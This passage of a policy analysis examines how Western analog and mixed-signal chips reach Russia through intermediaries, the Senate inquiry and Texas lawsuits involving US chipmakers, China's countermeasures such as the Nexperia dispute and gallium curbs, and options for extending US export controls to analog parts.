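The Senate subcommittee asked AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments how many chips they shipped to countries that Russian buyers might buy through. The four companies' combined exports to Armenia, Finland, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Turkey nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022. They then declined somewhat, but in 2023 exports to Kazakhstan were still more than 550 times their 2021 level, exports to Armenia nearly 12 times, and exports to Turkey 2.4 times.

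Kazakhstan did not develop an electronics industry in two years that would explain the 550-fold increase in its purchases, and the subcommittee saw few explanations other than the war. But the increase is also that large because Kazakhstan bought so little before. KSE and the subcommittee consider China and Hong Kong responsible for the vast majority of the chips that still reach Russia. The four companies' exports to China and Hong Kong fell each year from 2021 to 2023, but this is not evidence for or against that view, because Russia needs too few chips to change the total.

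Testimony to the subcommittee put Russia's imports of high-priority goods at $8.8 billion for the first ten months of 2023, or about $10.6 billion a year. China imported $349 billion of chips that year. Even if all of Russia's high-priority imports had been chips from China's supply, they would have equaled about 3 percent of China's chip imports. The $8.8 billion of goods arrived in more than 800,000 transactions, averaging about $11,000 each.

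To separate diversion from ordinary growth in trade, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), by Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, compared Western exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods to Russia's neighbors in the Caucasus and Central Asia. Exports of the sanctioned goods rose more, as one would expect if traders were sending them on to Russia, but the increase replaced only a small part of the direct trade that Russia had lost. The study covered sanctioned goods in general, most of which are much bulkier than chips. Because a company can send a year's supply of amplifiers for a drone factory by courier, the share replaced may have been larger for chips.

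Vlasiuk says American and European parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* described a network run by Russian intelligence officers since Soviet times, with hubs such as Hong Kong and Malaysia. It also reported that some exporters did not know who the end user was and others preferred not to ask.

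### Four chipmakers before the Senate

The subcommittee spent a year examining whether the four companies did ask. It described their efforts as "abjectly lacking", and its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told their executives that manufacturers were "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from Russia, Defense One (2024) reported. In its report, the subcommittee argued that the companies could have discovered suspicious customers much sooner, but it did not accuse any of them of illegally shipping a particular chip to Russia.

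In early 2024, BIS gave each of the four companies customs data and asked it to compare the names with its own sales records. All four found buyers in their distribution chains who might be supplying Russia, and took steps to stop selling to them. Similar data had been on sale for some time, and KSE had used it for a report in June 2023. Several banks, but no chipmakers, contacted KSE after that report to ask how to get the data and what warning signs to look for. When AMD later ran a special search with commercial risk software, it identified 11 more suspicious companies.

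Texas Instruments had an additional weakness because it sells directly through its website. Customers did not have to name an end user, but ticked a box confirming that they were not military buyers and that the chips were not for military use. When BIS asked about purchases by one person who appeared to be helping Russia, the company could provide only these ticked boxes. Texas Instruments told the subcommittee that its website also explains the export rules and requires customers to accept them.

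The companies also differed in how they handled requests to trace parts. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones, sends manufacturers the markings on components it has found and asks when they shipped the parts and to whom.

| Company | Requests | Response by mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | At least 23 | Answered in 3 to 4 months, with distributor and end user where it had them |
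| Intel | At least 31 | Answered in 1 to 14 months, in one case by pointing to its public list of distributors |
| Analog Devices | 20 | None as of March; contacted the organization in July |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 | No findings provided as of July 18 |

Analog Devices said it contacted the organization after learning that it was a trusted partner of the American government. Texas Instruments began researching the organization's requests in February 2024, after the subcommittee had announced a hearing with a witness from the organization. The two analog makers had the worst records. Part of the reason may be that a company selling tens of thousands of products through many distributors has a harder search than one selling a few hundred processors. But neither company gave the subcommittee that explanation for leaving requests unanswered, and Texas Instruments had some of them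 for almost two years.

BIS recommends that companies audit their whole export compliance program every year, but none of the four did, and none audited all of its distributors annually. The subcommittee recommended that the companies do both, answer trace requests faster, and have BIS regularly review their compliance plans. These recommendations did not create new legal duties.

Better screening would catch some diversion, particularly by buyers whose names already appear in Russian customs records. It is less likely to catch a new Hong Kong company that orders a few thousand voltage regulators from a reseller two steps removed from the distributor, because the manufacturer may never learn that company's name.

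### The Texas lawsuits

In December 2025, about 20 Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks, including the families of 14 people who had died, filed five suits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics, according to Reform Austin's *U.S. Technology in Russian Missiles?*. Each suit asks for more than $1 million. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew or should have known that some of their customers were supplying Russia.

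The defendants moved the cases from state to federal court in February 2026 (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*). On May 19 Judge Sidney Fitzwater heard their motion to dismiss and said he would rule in the coming weeks. The hearing was largely about causation (Curriden, 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). Tom Melsheimer, representing Texas Instruments, said the plaintiffs had to show that the chips in the particular missiles came from the defendants and got there through misconduct. He argued that the plaintiffs had undermined their own case by saying that these weapons contained chips from many manufacturers.

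Intel's lawyer added that export control is a federal matter, so a Texas jury cannot decide whether a company exported carelessly. The defendants also said the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. The plaintiffs replied that war suspends the deadline, and that federal rules already require exporters to know their customers and look for red flags. Fitzwater asked how a court would know what ordinary care is for a chip seller, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it would know from "expert testimony and common sense."

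Proving causation is probably the plaintiffs' biggest difficulty. To connect a chip with a particular attack, they need the wreckage of that weapon, a readable marking and a record of each sale. Even a readable marking usually traces an analog chip only to its batch, which may have gone to hundreds of customers. Tracing may be easier in a newer case about finished network devices, which normally have individual serial numbers. In August 2026, Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families sued the American company Ubiquiti in Manhattan over wireless equipment that they say Russia used to control drones, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*.

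### Higher costs or a failed embargo?

The allied governments say their controls have hindered Russia's ability to wage war. Critics point out that the drones reaching Kyiv still contain new American chips. Both can be true, because controls can make production more expensive without making it impossible. The evidence that the controls hindered Russia is stronger for 2022 than for later years. Imports fell 46 percent within six months, which is a large drop even allowing for gaps in the data, but they later recovered.

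Higher prices probably matter less for analog chips than for almost anything else Russia imports. If the 98 foreign components in a Geran-4 cost an average of $10 each before the controls, and intermediaries tripled the price, the drone would cost $1,960 more to build. Cost estimates for the simpler Geran-2 start at about $20,000, so a defense ministry at war would hardly change its plans over such an increase. Tripling the price of a $30,000 accelerator would be a serious expense for a buyer that needs thousands of them.

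The delay also appears modest. The newest timing chip in the Geran-4 dates from March 2026, and Ukraine shot the drone down on August 12. In about five months, the chip went from the factory through intermediaries, onto a circuit board and into a drone that Russia launched. Lawful supply chains can take as long. One chip is limited evidence, and slower shipments may have delayed other weapons, but this case shows that evasion doesn't always take years.

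The controls may still have had an effect even though production continued. Russia has spent heavily on new factories and workers, and nobody knows how many more drones and missiles it would have built with free access to Western parts. A missile designer who has to replace a regulator with a different one may also need to change the board and repeat the tests, and that work doesn't appear in customs data or wreckage.

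China's role has changed most since 2022. In August 2022, RUSI's Gary Somerville doubted that Russia could reproduce many of the critical chips at the same level of sophistication and on the same scale (*'Silicon Lifeline'*, RUSI, 2022). Russia still seems unable to do so, but for the Geran-2 drone it found Chinese replacements for much of what it had bought from the West, and Chinese suppliers can sell those without having to evade sanctions. For drones that do not need exceptional performance, the controls seem to have changed who supplies the parts more than how many drones Russia can build.

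The newer drones are harder to interpret. Shumlianskyi considers their American parts a persistent weakness in Russia's effort to reduce its dependence. If so, tighter enforcement could still hurt Russia. But the Chinese companies that build the flight computers may use American chips because they know them well and can buy them easily. In that case, they could switch if the supply became unreliable, at least for regulators, diodes and ordinary amplifiers. Replacing a fast converter or a specialized navigation chip would take longer.

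Weak enforcement makes it hard to judge the export controls themselves. From January 2025 to November 2026, BIS imposed six corporate penalties totaling $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to a count by the law firm Gibson Dunn cited by YAC News. The Justice Department disbanded its special unit for Russian sanctions cases in February 2025. An intermediary in Hong Kong who earned a 70 percent markup on American regulator chips during that period ran little risk of punishment. More inspections and Entity List additions would have raised that risk but would not have stopped the Chinese substitutes.

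## What would wider controls cost, and how has China answered such pressure?

About 20 percent of Texas Instruments' revenue in 2025 came from customers headquartered in China, but about 50 percent came from products it shipped into the country, according to its *Form 10-K*. On total revenue of $17.68 billion, those shares are about $3.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Most of the difference is probably chips for foreign companies that assemble their products in China. A control aimed at Chinese buyers would therefore put far less revenue at risk than one that required a license for every shipment to China, which is how the rules for Russia work.

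### American revenue at stake

Neither figure is a forecast of losses. BIS could approve many licenses, and a control limited to fast converters would affect only a small part of a catalog of more than 80,000 products.

Analog Devices is growing faster, with revenue up 38 percent to $15.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in October 2026, according to Faisal's *Analog Devices Beats Forecasts With a Record $15.2 Billion Year* (2026). Of its $11.0 billion in revenue for fiscal 2025, the Stock Analysis data page *Analog Devices, Inc. (ADI)* lists $3.24 billion from the United States, $2.29 billion from Europe, $0.99 billion from Japan and $0.16 billion from the rest of the Americas. That leaves about $4.3 billion for China and the rest of Asia together, up from $3.3 billion the year before.

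Onsemi, Microchip, Skyworks and Qorvo also sell to Chinese factories. Skyworks and Qorvo mostly make RF chips for phones, so many of their parts end up in phones from foreign brands such as Apple.

Lost sales would cut into research budgets. In the nine months to August 1, 2026, Analog Devices kept 67 cents of every dollar of revenue after production costs and spent $1.5 billion on research and development, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). At that margin, losing $1 billion of sales would remove about $670 million of gross profit, equal to nearly half of its research spending in those months. Texas Instruments warns investors that many of its costs are fixed because it owns most of its plants, so its profits would fall faster than its sales.

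Both companies could sell some of the chips elsewhere, which is easier when demand is strong. Analog Devices' revenue grew by $4.2 billion in fiscal 2026, about as much as it had earned from Asia outside Japan the year before. But analog sales rise and fall in cycles, and export controls would probably outlast the current boom.

### Who could replace the supply

China's analog chip market was worth about 195 billion yuan ($27 billion) in 2024, according to industry estimates. U.S.-only controls would constrain Chinese customers only if they couldn't buy similar parts elsewhere, and ordinary parts have several large alternative suppliers. The figures below come from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *模拟芯片，好起来了* (2026) and, for Analog Devices, from its quarterly filing.

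| Company | Headquarters | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | United States | $5.46 billion |
| Analog Devices | United States | $4.02 billion (three months to August 1) |
| NXP | Netherlands | $3.50 billion |
| STMicroelectronics | Switzerland | $3.49 billion |
| Onsemi | United States | $1.60 billion |

The two European companies had 39 percent of this combined revenue. That isn't a market share, because the totals include processors and other digital products. They also leave out Germany's Infineon, the largest maker of power chips, and Japanese companies such as Renesas and Rohm.

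Chinese suppliers are much smaller. SG Micro, one of the largest Chinese analog specialists, had revenue of about 3.3 billion yuan in 2024, equal to less than 2 percent of the Chinese market. All domestic makers together hold very roughly 15 percent, according to Chinese industry estimates.

A sudden control would still have caused shortages in mid-2026, because no large supplier had much to spare. Analog Devices told customers that some products would take up to six months to arrive, according to TMTPost's *模拟芯片大厂亚德诺发通知信*. Wallstreetcn reported that delivery times at Texas Instruments had lengthened by several weeks and that STMicroelectronics was receiving almost twice as many orders as it could ship.

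Over a year or two, suppliers could swap customers. If Texas Instruments sold a German carmaker the regulators it now sends to Shenzhen, STMicroelectronics could send more of its own there. The obstacle is testing the replacements, because two regulators with the same voltage and current ratings can differ in pin layout or in how they respond to a sudden load.

Fast converters have far fewer suppliers. Teledyne e2v makes some of them in Grenoble, but it has an American parent, and French exporters face the same Wassenaar limits. Restricting these converters is more likely to limit China's supply, but the United States already requires a license to send them there. Wider controls would mostly extend to parts that China can get elsewhere.

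### How Huawei replaced its RF chips

Huawei is the best-documented case of a Chinese company that lost its American analog suppliers. The United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. In the fiscal year before the listing, Qorvo received $469 million in revenue from Huawei, 15 percent of its total, largely from RF chips for phones.

Huawei found substitutes within months. It released the Mate 30 phone that September, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December that the bank UBS and the Japanese laboratory Fomalhaut Techno Solutions had taken one apart and found no American parts. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, had supplied power amplifiers in place of those from Qorvo and Skyworks. Other RF modules came from the Japanese company Murata.

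This worked because HiSilicon could still have its designs made abroad and Japanese companies could still sell to Huawei. In August 2020 BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to nearly any chip made with American tools, which closed both routes. Huawei's P50, released in 2021, had no 5G, and analysts blamed a shortage of 5G RF parts. Huawei returned to 5G speeds in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, which contained Chinese RF parts. Fomalhaut estimated for the newspaper *Nikkei* that Chinese components made up 47 percent of that phone's value, compared with 29 percent for a similar model from 2020.

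The American listing held Huawei's phone business back for a few months, and the rule that also covered foreign suppliers held it back for about three years. RF chips explain only part of the longer delay, because Huawei also needed a Chinese foundry to make its processor. Revenue at its consumer business fell by half in 2021 while it waited. But Chinese RF companies gained a demanding customer that previously had little reason to try their products.

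Less is known about Huawei's base stations, which need faster converters than phones do. Fomalhaut took one apart in 2020 and found that American parts still made up more than a quarter of its cost, including power chips from Texas Instruments and Onsemi. Huawei had built up large stocks before the rules tightened. Independent teardowns of its later base stations are rare, so it is hard to tell how quickly Huawei replaced its American converters, or whether the replacements are as good.

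### The anti-dumping case against American chips

On September 13, 2025, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips. Such an investigation can lead to import duties if it finds that foreign companies sold goods below their normal value and harmed local producers. MOFCOM announced it a day before trade talks in Madrid and shortly after the United States sanctioned more Chinese companies. The ministry began its explanation by accusing the United States of abusing export controls.

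The case covers two kinds of chip made at 40 nanometers or above. Interface chips carry data between circuits, and gate drivers supply the bursts of current that switch power transistors on and off. The South China Morning Post reports that home appliances and industrial motor drives use many of these chips, and names Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Onsemi and Broadcom as the companies most likely to suffer.

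A semiconductor association in Jiangsu province had submitted the complaint. The association said that imports of these chips rose 37 percent from 2022 to 2024 while their prices fell 52 percent, according to Yicai's *China Launches Probes of US Chip Sector*. If the 37 percent refers to quantity, the value of the imports fell by about a third (1.37 × 0.48 = 0.66). TrendForce (2025), a market research company, reported an alleged dumping margin of more than 300 percent, which means a chip sold for $1 in China should have cost over $4.

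Dumping is not the only explanation for the fall in prices. Texas Instruments cut prices in 2023 to defend its share of the Chinese market, as Tom's Hardware's *China launches anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips* reports, but the whole industry also had too much stock after the pandemic. By July 2026, the company was raising analog prices for the first time in years, according to *Texas Instruments sees China EV surge and rising analog prices* (Chen, 2026). These increases weaken the case for duties now, although the investigation concerns sales in 2024.

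TrendForce puts the American share of the Chinese market for these chips at 41 percent on average, so duties would hurt. But Sinolytics, a consultancy, notes that the case's 40-nanometer threshold matches what Chinese factories can make, which would limit disruption in China. Fast converters made on more advanced processes would be much harder for Chinese customers to replace, and the case leaves them out.

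American companies might avoid some of the duties by using wafers made outside the United States. China's semiconductor industry association told importers in April 2025 that a chip's origin for customs purposes is the place where its wafer was made. Texas Instruments also makes wafers in Asia and Europe, but its newest and cheapest capacity is in Texas and Utah.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a trade truce that autumn, an American official said that China would end its anti-dumping investigations into American chip companies, according to SupplyChainBrain. But Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation* lists the questionnaire stage as ending on November 28, 2025, about four weeks after that statement. The ministry's deadline for a decision was September 13, 2026, which it could extend by six months. It does not appear to have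 published a ruling, an extension or a notice formally ending the case. Even if the case is dormant, the ministry could probably revive it or open a similar one quickly if Washington restricted ordinary analog chips.

### Nexperia and the carmakers

The Nexperia dispute showed much more clearly what happens when shipments of simple chips stop. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and basic logic chips. It ships more than 100 billion of them a year, often at a price of a few cents or less each. It made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but packaged about 70 percent of its products in China.

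The United States added Wingtech to the Entity List in December 2024. At the end of September 2025, the American 50 percent ownership rule extended the same restrictions to its subsidiary Nexperia. According to Caixin's *U.S. Formally Suspends Sweeping Export Control Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. Within a day of the rule's publication, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing economic security. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

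On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Carmakers began to run short within weeks. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28 and cut output in the United States and Canada. In November the company estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Other manufacturers searched for substitutes, but the process was slow because a carmaker must test even a cheap diode before using it in a braking or lighting system.

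China started granting exemptions for civilian customers in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. MOFCOM (2025) called the suspension a first step in the right direction but said it did not address the root cause of the dispute. By then Nexperia's Dutch management had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, so the company remained divided even after exports resumed.

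The Chinese side now says it has replaced those wafers. At a launch in Shanghai in August 2026, its top executive said it had begun mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff, as Zhang reported in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). The article appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, and the claim gives little information about quality or volume. Still, the larger wafers could be an advantage. Texas Instruments says an unpackaged chip from a 12-inch wafer costs about 40 percent less than one from an 8-inch wafer.

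If the United States restricts simple parts, China could respond by stopping exports from the packaging plants that Western carmakers and equipment makers depend on, as it has done before. When it did, Honda's loss over a few months was more than a quarter of what Texas Instruments earns in a year from customers headquartered in China.

### Gallium

China can also restrict the materials for RF chips. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers need to make gallium arsenide and gallium nitride. It began requiring export licenses for gallium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States in principle, immediately after Washington announced new controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment (WorldECR, 2025).

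China suspended the ban on November 9, 2025, as part of the truce. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) says the suspension will now last until January 27, 2027. The license requirement is separate from the ban, but Fortune (2025) reports that the White House said China would issue general licenses for American users and their suppliers. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes are still banned.

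How much a renewed gallium ban would hurt depends on the type of chip. A 6-inch gallium arsenide wafer contains about 30 grams of gallium, nearly half its weight. Radar makers usually grow gallium nitride on silicon carbide in a layer about two thousandths of a millimeter thick, which holds only about a fifth of a gram of gallium. Manufacturing wastes several times that amount, but a small stockpile would still make many wafers. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so it could also recycle more or pay for new production elsewhere. A ban would probably raise prices and cause a difficult year or two, especially for phone chips, but not stop radar production for long.

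The rest of the truce has similarly short deadlines. China extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff on American goods for two months from November 10, 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension* (2026). The American suspension of the 50 percent rule ends on January 10. MOFCOM has until December 27 to finish an investigation into American practices that it says disrupt global supply chains, according to Xie's *商务部：延长对美国相关做法措施贸易壁垒调查期限* (2026).

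China held back from retaliating after the American accelerator rules of November 2026. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces them and that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. A new control on thousands of ordinary parts would affect far more Chinese manufacturers than those rules do, so China's restraint over accelerators is weak evidence of how it would respond.

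### Chinese converters and RF chips

Chinese companies now advertise converters well above the export limits. In 2025 Chengdu Sino-Microelectronics, which sells mainly to military and aerospace customers, announced a four-channel, 12-bit ADC that samples at 16 GSPS. That is 40 times the American limit for a 12-bit converter sold alone. Analog Devices' AD9084, one of the fastest American products, combines four 12-bit ADCs at 20 GSPS with DACs and digital processing.

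The Chinese converter is only 20 percent slower, but the two products could still differ by two or more effective bits. A converter this fast interleaves many slower ones, and its designer has to correct mismatches among them that change with temperature and age. The announcement also doesn't show how many working chips the company can make or whether they perform as well after years in an aircraft. Independent measurements of both products at the same input frequency would be much better evidence than the announcement.

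Research is another sign of progress. Since 2023, China has had more papers than any other country at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, where designers present many of the best new converters. A record-setting laboratory chip shows that China has engineers who can design at that level, although a reliable product can still be years away.

China is further along in producing RF chips. The Chinese companies Maxscend and Vanchip sell 5G phone modules that combine amplifiers, switches and filters, a business that American and Japanese companies dominated in 2019. High-performance filters remain a weakness, partly because foreign companies hold many of the patents. State-owned institutes also make gallium nitride amplifiers for Chinese military radars. In 2013, as the Shih case shows, a state weapons developer still turned to the American company Cree for its microwave chips.

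### Delay against self-reliance

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Charles Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a more critical study, published in September 2026, which found that American controls had helped China remove weak points from its supply chains and had benefited Chinese companies.

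The second argument is hard to assess because it is unclear what China would have done without the controls. Its government created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and set ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015, several years before Huawei lost its suppliers. The controls more clearly changed the behavior of Chinese customers. A phone maker that can buy a proven amplifier from Qorvo will not spend months helping a new supplier fix its product. Once Qorvo cannot deliver, the new supplier gets orders, test results and money for its next design.

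Supporters of strict controls reply that a few years can matter a great deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of AI chips, estimates that robust enforcement would double the American lead over China in computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve times. By 2030 the lead could be from five to seventeen times, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows. People who expect AI systems to start improving themselves soon, consider a large lead in those years decisive. Opponents of strict controls think tightening them would only speed up Chinese self-reliance.

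That argument is harder to apply to analog parts. Armed forces use a radar for decades, so a temporary lead in amplifiers would seldom decide much, except during or just before a war. The delay would also be short for simple parts. If the Nexperia claim is even roughly right, a Chinese manufacturer needed less than a year to replace European wafers for diodes and transistors.

The argument that controls would delay China is strongest for the fastest and most accurate converters. Engineers learn to correct these converters' errors over several product generations, and a buyer who takes a finished chip apart can copy its layout without learning why the designers chose it or how they calibrate the chip. A Chinese radar using a converter with one less effective bit might miss some weak echoes next to strong ones. Even if Chinese companies close that gap within five years, radars that enter production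 before then may keep the weaker parts for much of their service lives.

Controls on ordinary parts could even shorten that delay. Texas Instruments and Analog Devices fund difficult products partly with profits from thousands of easy ones, and their Chinese competitors would like to do the same. If the United States blocked sales of American voltage regulators and amplifiers to China, companies such as SG Micro would gain part of a $27 billion market and have more money to develop fast converters.

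## How could controls be extended to analog parts, and what would each route catch?

Washington could extend its controls by changing performance limits, by listing customs codes, or by restricting particular buyers, uses or chipmaking supplies. Three sample parts show how differently these routes would work:

- **A 14-bit converter at 200 MSPS.** It is fast enough for a radar with a bandwidth just under 100 megahertz. The limit in 3A001 is 250 MSPS, so the converter is only in the anti-terrorism tier, 3A991.
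- **A general-purpose power regulator.** It costs about a dollar and is EAR99.
- **An analog AI chip for data centers, made at 40 nanometers.** Like the hybrid chip in the earlier example, it has a TPP of 6,400 if its analog arithmetic counts and 800 if it does not. Its analog arrays do 700 trillion operations per second, and its digital cores alone are fast enough to put it in 3A991.

An ordinary Chinese manufacturer can buy the converter and the regulator without a license, and on the narrow reading of 3A090 it can buy the AI chip too.

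| Route | Converter | Regulator | Analog AI chip | Help needed from allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the 3A001 limits | Yes, if the 14-bit limit falls below 200 MSPS | No | No | Wassenaar consensus or matching national limits |
| Put analog computing back into 3A090 | No | No | Yes | Little at present |
| HS codes for China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly every chipmaking country |
| Entity List | Listed buyers | Listed buyers | Listed buyers | Similar lists, or acceptance of American rules |
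| Military end-user rule as it stands | Military buyers | No | Military buyers | Similar rules on military use |
| End-use rule as it stands | Supercomputers, advanced chip plants, toolmakers | Advanced chip plants | Supercomputers, advanced chip plants, toolmakers | Similar rules for ordinary parts |
| Design tools, equipment, materials | Only Chinese substitutes | Only Chinese substitutes | Only Chinese substitutes | Japan and the Netherlands above all |

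### Lower limits for converters

Returning the 14-bit limit to its 2011 level of 125 MSPS would put the sample converter on the main list. The exception for friendly countries would still cover most sales outside China, so most of the new paperwork would be for exports to China.

3A001 would still not cover the regulator, because it has no measure that applies to it. It would also miss the AI chip, even though the chip contains many converters. If each output wire adds up 256 products, one conversion accounts for about 512 operations, so 700 trillion operations per second require about 1.4 trillion conversions per second. With one converter on each of 16,384 output wires, as many as IBM's research chip has, each converter would run at only about 83 MSPS. The limit for an 8-bit converter is 1,300 MSPS, and the rule applies it to the fastest channel rather than the total.

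A lower Wassenaar limit would need Russia's consent. The United States could act alone, as it did on AI accelerators in 2022, or with a smaller group, as it did on cryogenic chips. Acting alone would work better for fast converters than for most analog parts, because American companies make so many of the fast converters.

No bill or BIS notice from 2025 or 2026 appears to propose lower converter limits. The SCALE Act, a bill on AI chips proposed by House Select Committee on China chair John Moolenaar, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would let American companies sell chips up to 110 percent as powerful as those that adversaries can make at scale, MeriTalk reports. The same formula might loosen the controls on converters. If officials accepted the 16 GSPS converter from Chengdu as proof of production at scale, the 12-bit limit would rise to 17.6 GSPS, 44 times its present level.

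### Analog arithmetic in the accelerator entry

BIS could cover the analog AI chip by deleting the word "digital" from 3A090 and adding two sentences to the technical notes. One would define the bit length of an analog operation as that of its digital inputs. The other would count a multiplication once even if the chip splits it among several memory devices. The sample chip would then score 6,400 without dispute.

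Few other products would come under control by accident. An RF chip that steers an antenna beam also multiplies and adds signals, but with 16 antennas and 1 gigahertz of bandwidth it does only about 0.06 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, that gives it a score of about 0.5.

The change would also bring the chip under the November 2026 rule on data centers, which covers items in 3A090 and a few related entries, according to Morrison Foerster. A data center serving Chinese companies would exceed the limit of 12 million if it had more than 1,875 of these chips.

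Covering weaker analog chips would require another rule change, because performance density counts only dies with non-planar transistors. If BIS also counted planar dies in chips that have no other kind, a 400-square-millimeter analog chip with a TPP of 3,000 would have a density of 7.5, above the 5.92 threshold. This change would still leave circuits that solve equations without a score.

This route requires little from allies for now because so few companies sell such chips, and the foreign direct product rule already covers many accelerators made abroad. It would not affect chips that a Chinese company designs and makes in China. Nobody appears to have proposed restoring the analog test since BIS removed it, but the comment period on the November rule runs until January 19, 2027. The best argument for acting early is that hardly anyone would lose sales. But BIS would have to define products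 that barely exist, which is how the 2022 text ended up with its confusing count of operations.

### Customs codes for China

Heading 8542 covers all integrated circuits, so a Russian-style rule for China would catch all three parts without anyone having to check their data sheets. It would miss chips already mounted in finished equipment, unless BIS also listed the codes for that equipment.

Licensing would be a much larger task for China than for Russia, where the policy is to refuse nearly everything. BIS counted about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024. If 5 percent of them contained chips, that would be 89,000 shipments a year, while the agency handled roughly 38,000 license applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023. One license can cover many shipments, but BIS would still need either far more staff or a general license for civilian goods. A general license would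 bring back the problem of telling civilian buyers from military ones.

Allied cooperation matters most here. The countries that joined the controls on Russia did so after an invasion, and they gave up a small market. Controls on China would require European and Japanese chipmakers to give up one of their largest markets. If they kept selling there, they would take over the sales that American companies lost.

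No bill, BIS notice or prominent think-tank paper from the past two years appears to recommend extending export controls to analog and mixed-signal chips. American policy on China's older chips has focused more on imports. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative announced a tariff on Chinese semiconductors that starts at zero and rises in June 2027.

A milder version would use the codes only for screening. BIS could publish a short list of analog goods that Chinese weapons makers want, as it did for Russia, and ask exporters to look more closely at those orders without requiring a license for each.

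### Buyers

The Entity List can already cover all three parts, including the one-dollar regulator, if the buyer is on it. BIS added 143 organizations between March and October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

The suspended 50 percent rule would reach much further. It adds up the holdings of listed owners, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another would face restrictions even though neither controls it. The rule is the only broad extension to ordinary analog parts that the government has put into regulation. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it for two months, a delay short enough that the government can still use it in negotiations. The rule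 would still miss a new trading company with no listed owner.

Under the military end-user rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter needs a license if it knows that covered goods are going to the Chinese armed forces, the national police, an intelligence agency or a company whose work is intended to support military products. BIS lists some of these end users but warns that the list is incomplete, and the rule applies to unlisted ones too. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

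For China, the rule covers only the goods listed in a supplement to the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) added 3A991 to that supplement, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* still listed it in August 2026. A radar maker in Chengdu that isn't on any list therefore can't lawfully buy the sample converter or the AI chip from an American seller without a license, but it can buy the regulator that powers them.

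For Russia and Belarus, the same rule covers every item under American jurisdiction. BIS could extend that coverage to China with a very short amendment. Sales of the regulator chip to military buyers would then need a license, while washing-machine makers could still buy it freely. BIS can also require a license for a particular sale of any item by notifying the exporter of a risk of military use, which lets it stop a known shipment of regulator chips without changing the rule.

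This amendment would harm civilian trade less than any other way of restricting ordinary parts. But it would work only when the seller knows who the end user is, and a distributor's customer in Shenzhen may be three sales away from the radar maker. No current bill appears to propose the amendment.

Allied controls on exports for military use vary. Britain extended its military-use control to China in 2022, and Japan widened its rules for conventional weapons in October 2025. The EU allows its members to require licenses for unlisted goods with a military use in countries under an arms embargo, but the members have not agreed on whether the EU's 1989 political declaration against arms sales to China counts as an embargo.

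### Supercomputers, chip plants and toolmakers

Some analog parts already need a license because of how a Chinese customer will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which introduced the accelerator thresholds, also restricted supplies for supercomputers and chip plants. These supply restrictions are now in section 744.23 of the bureau's regulations, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, and apply when the exporter knows of the use.

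| Use in China | Converter | Regulator | Analog AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, running or repairing a supercomputer | License | No license | License |
| Making chips at an advanced plant | License | License | License |
| Making chips at a plant whose technology the seller doesn't know | No license | No license | No license |
| Making chipmaking equipment | License | No license | License |

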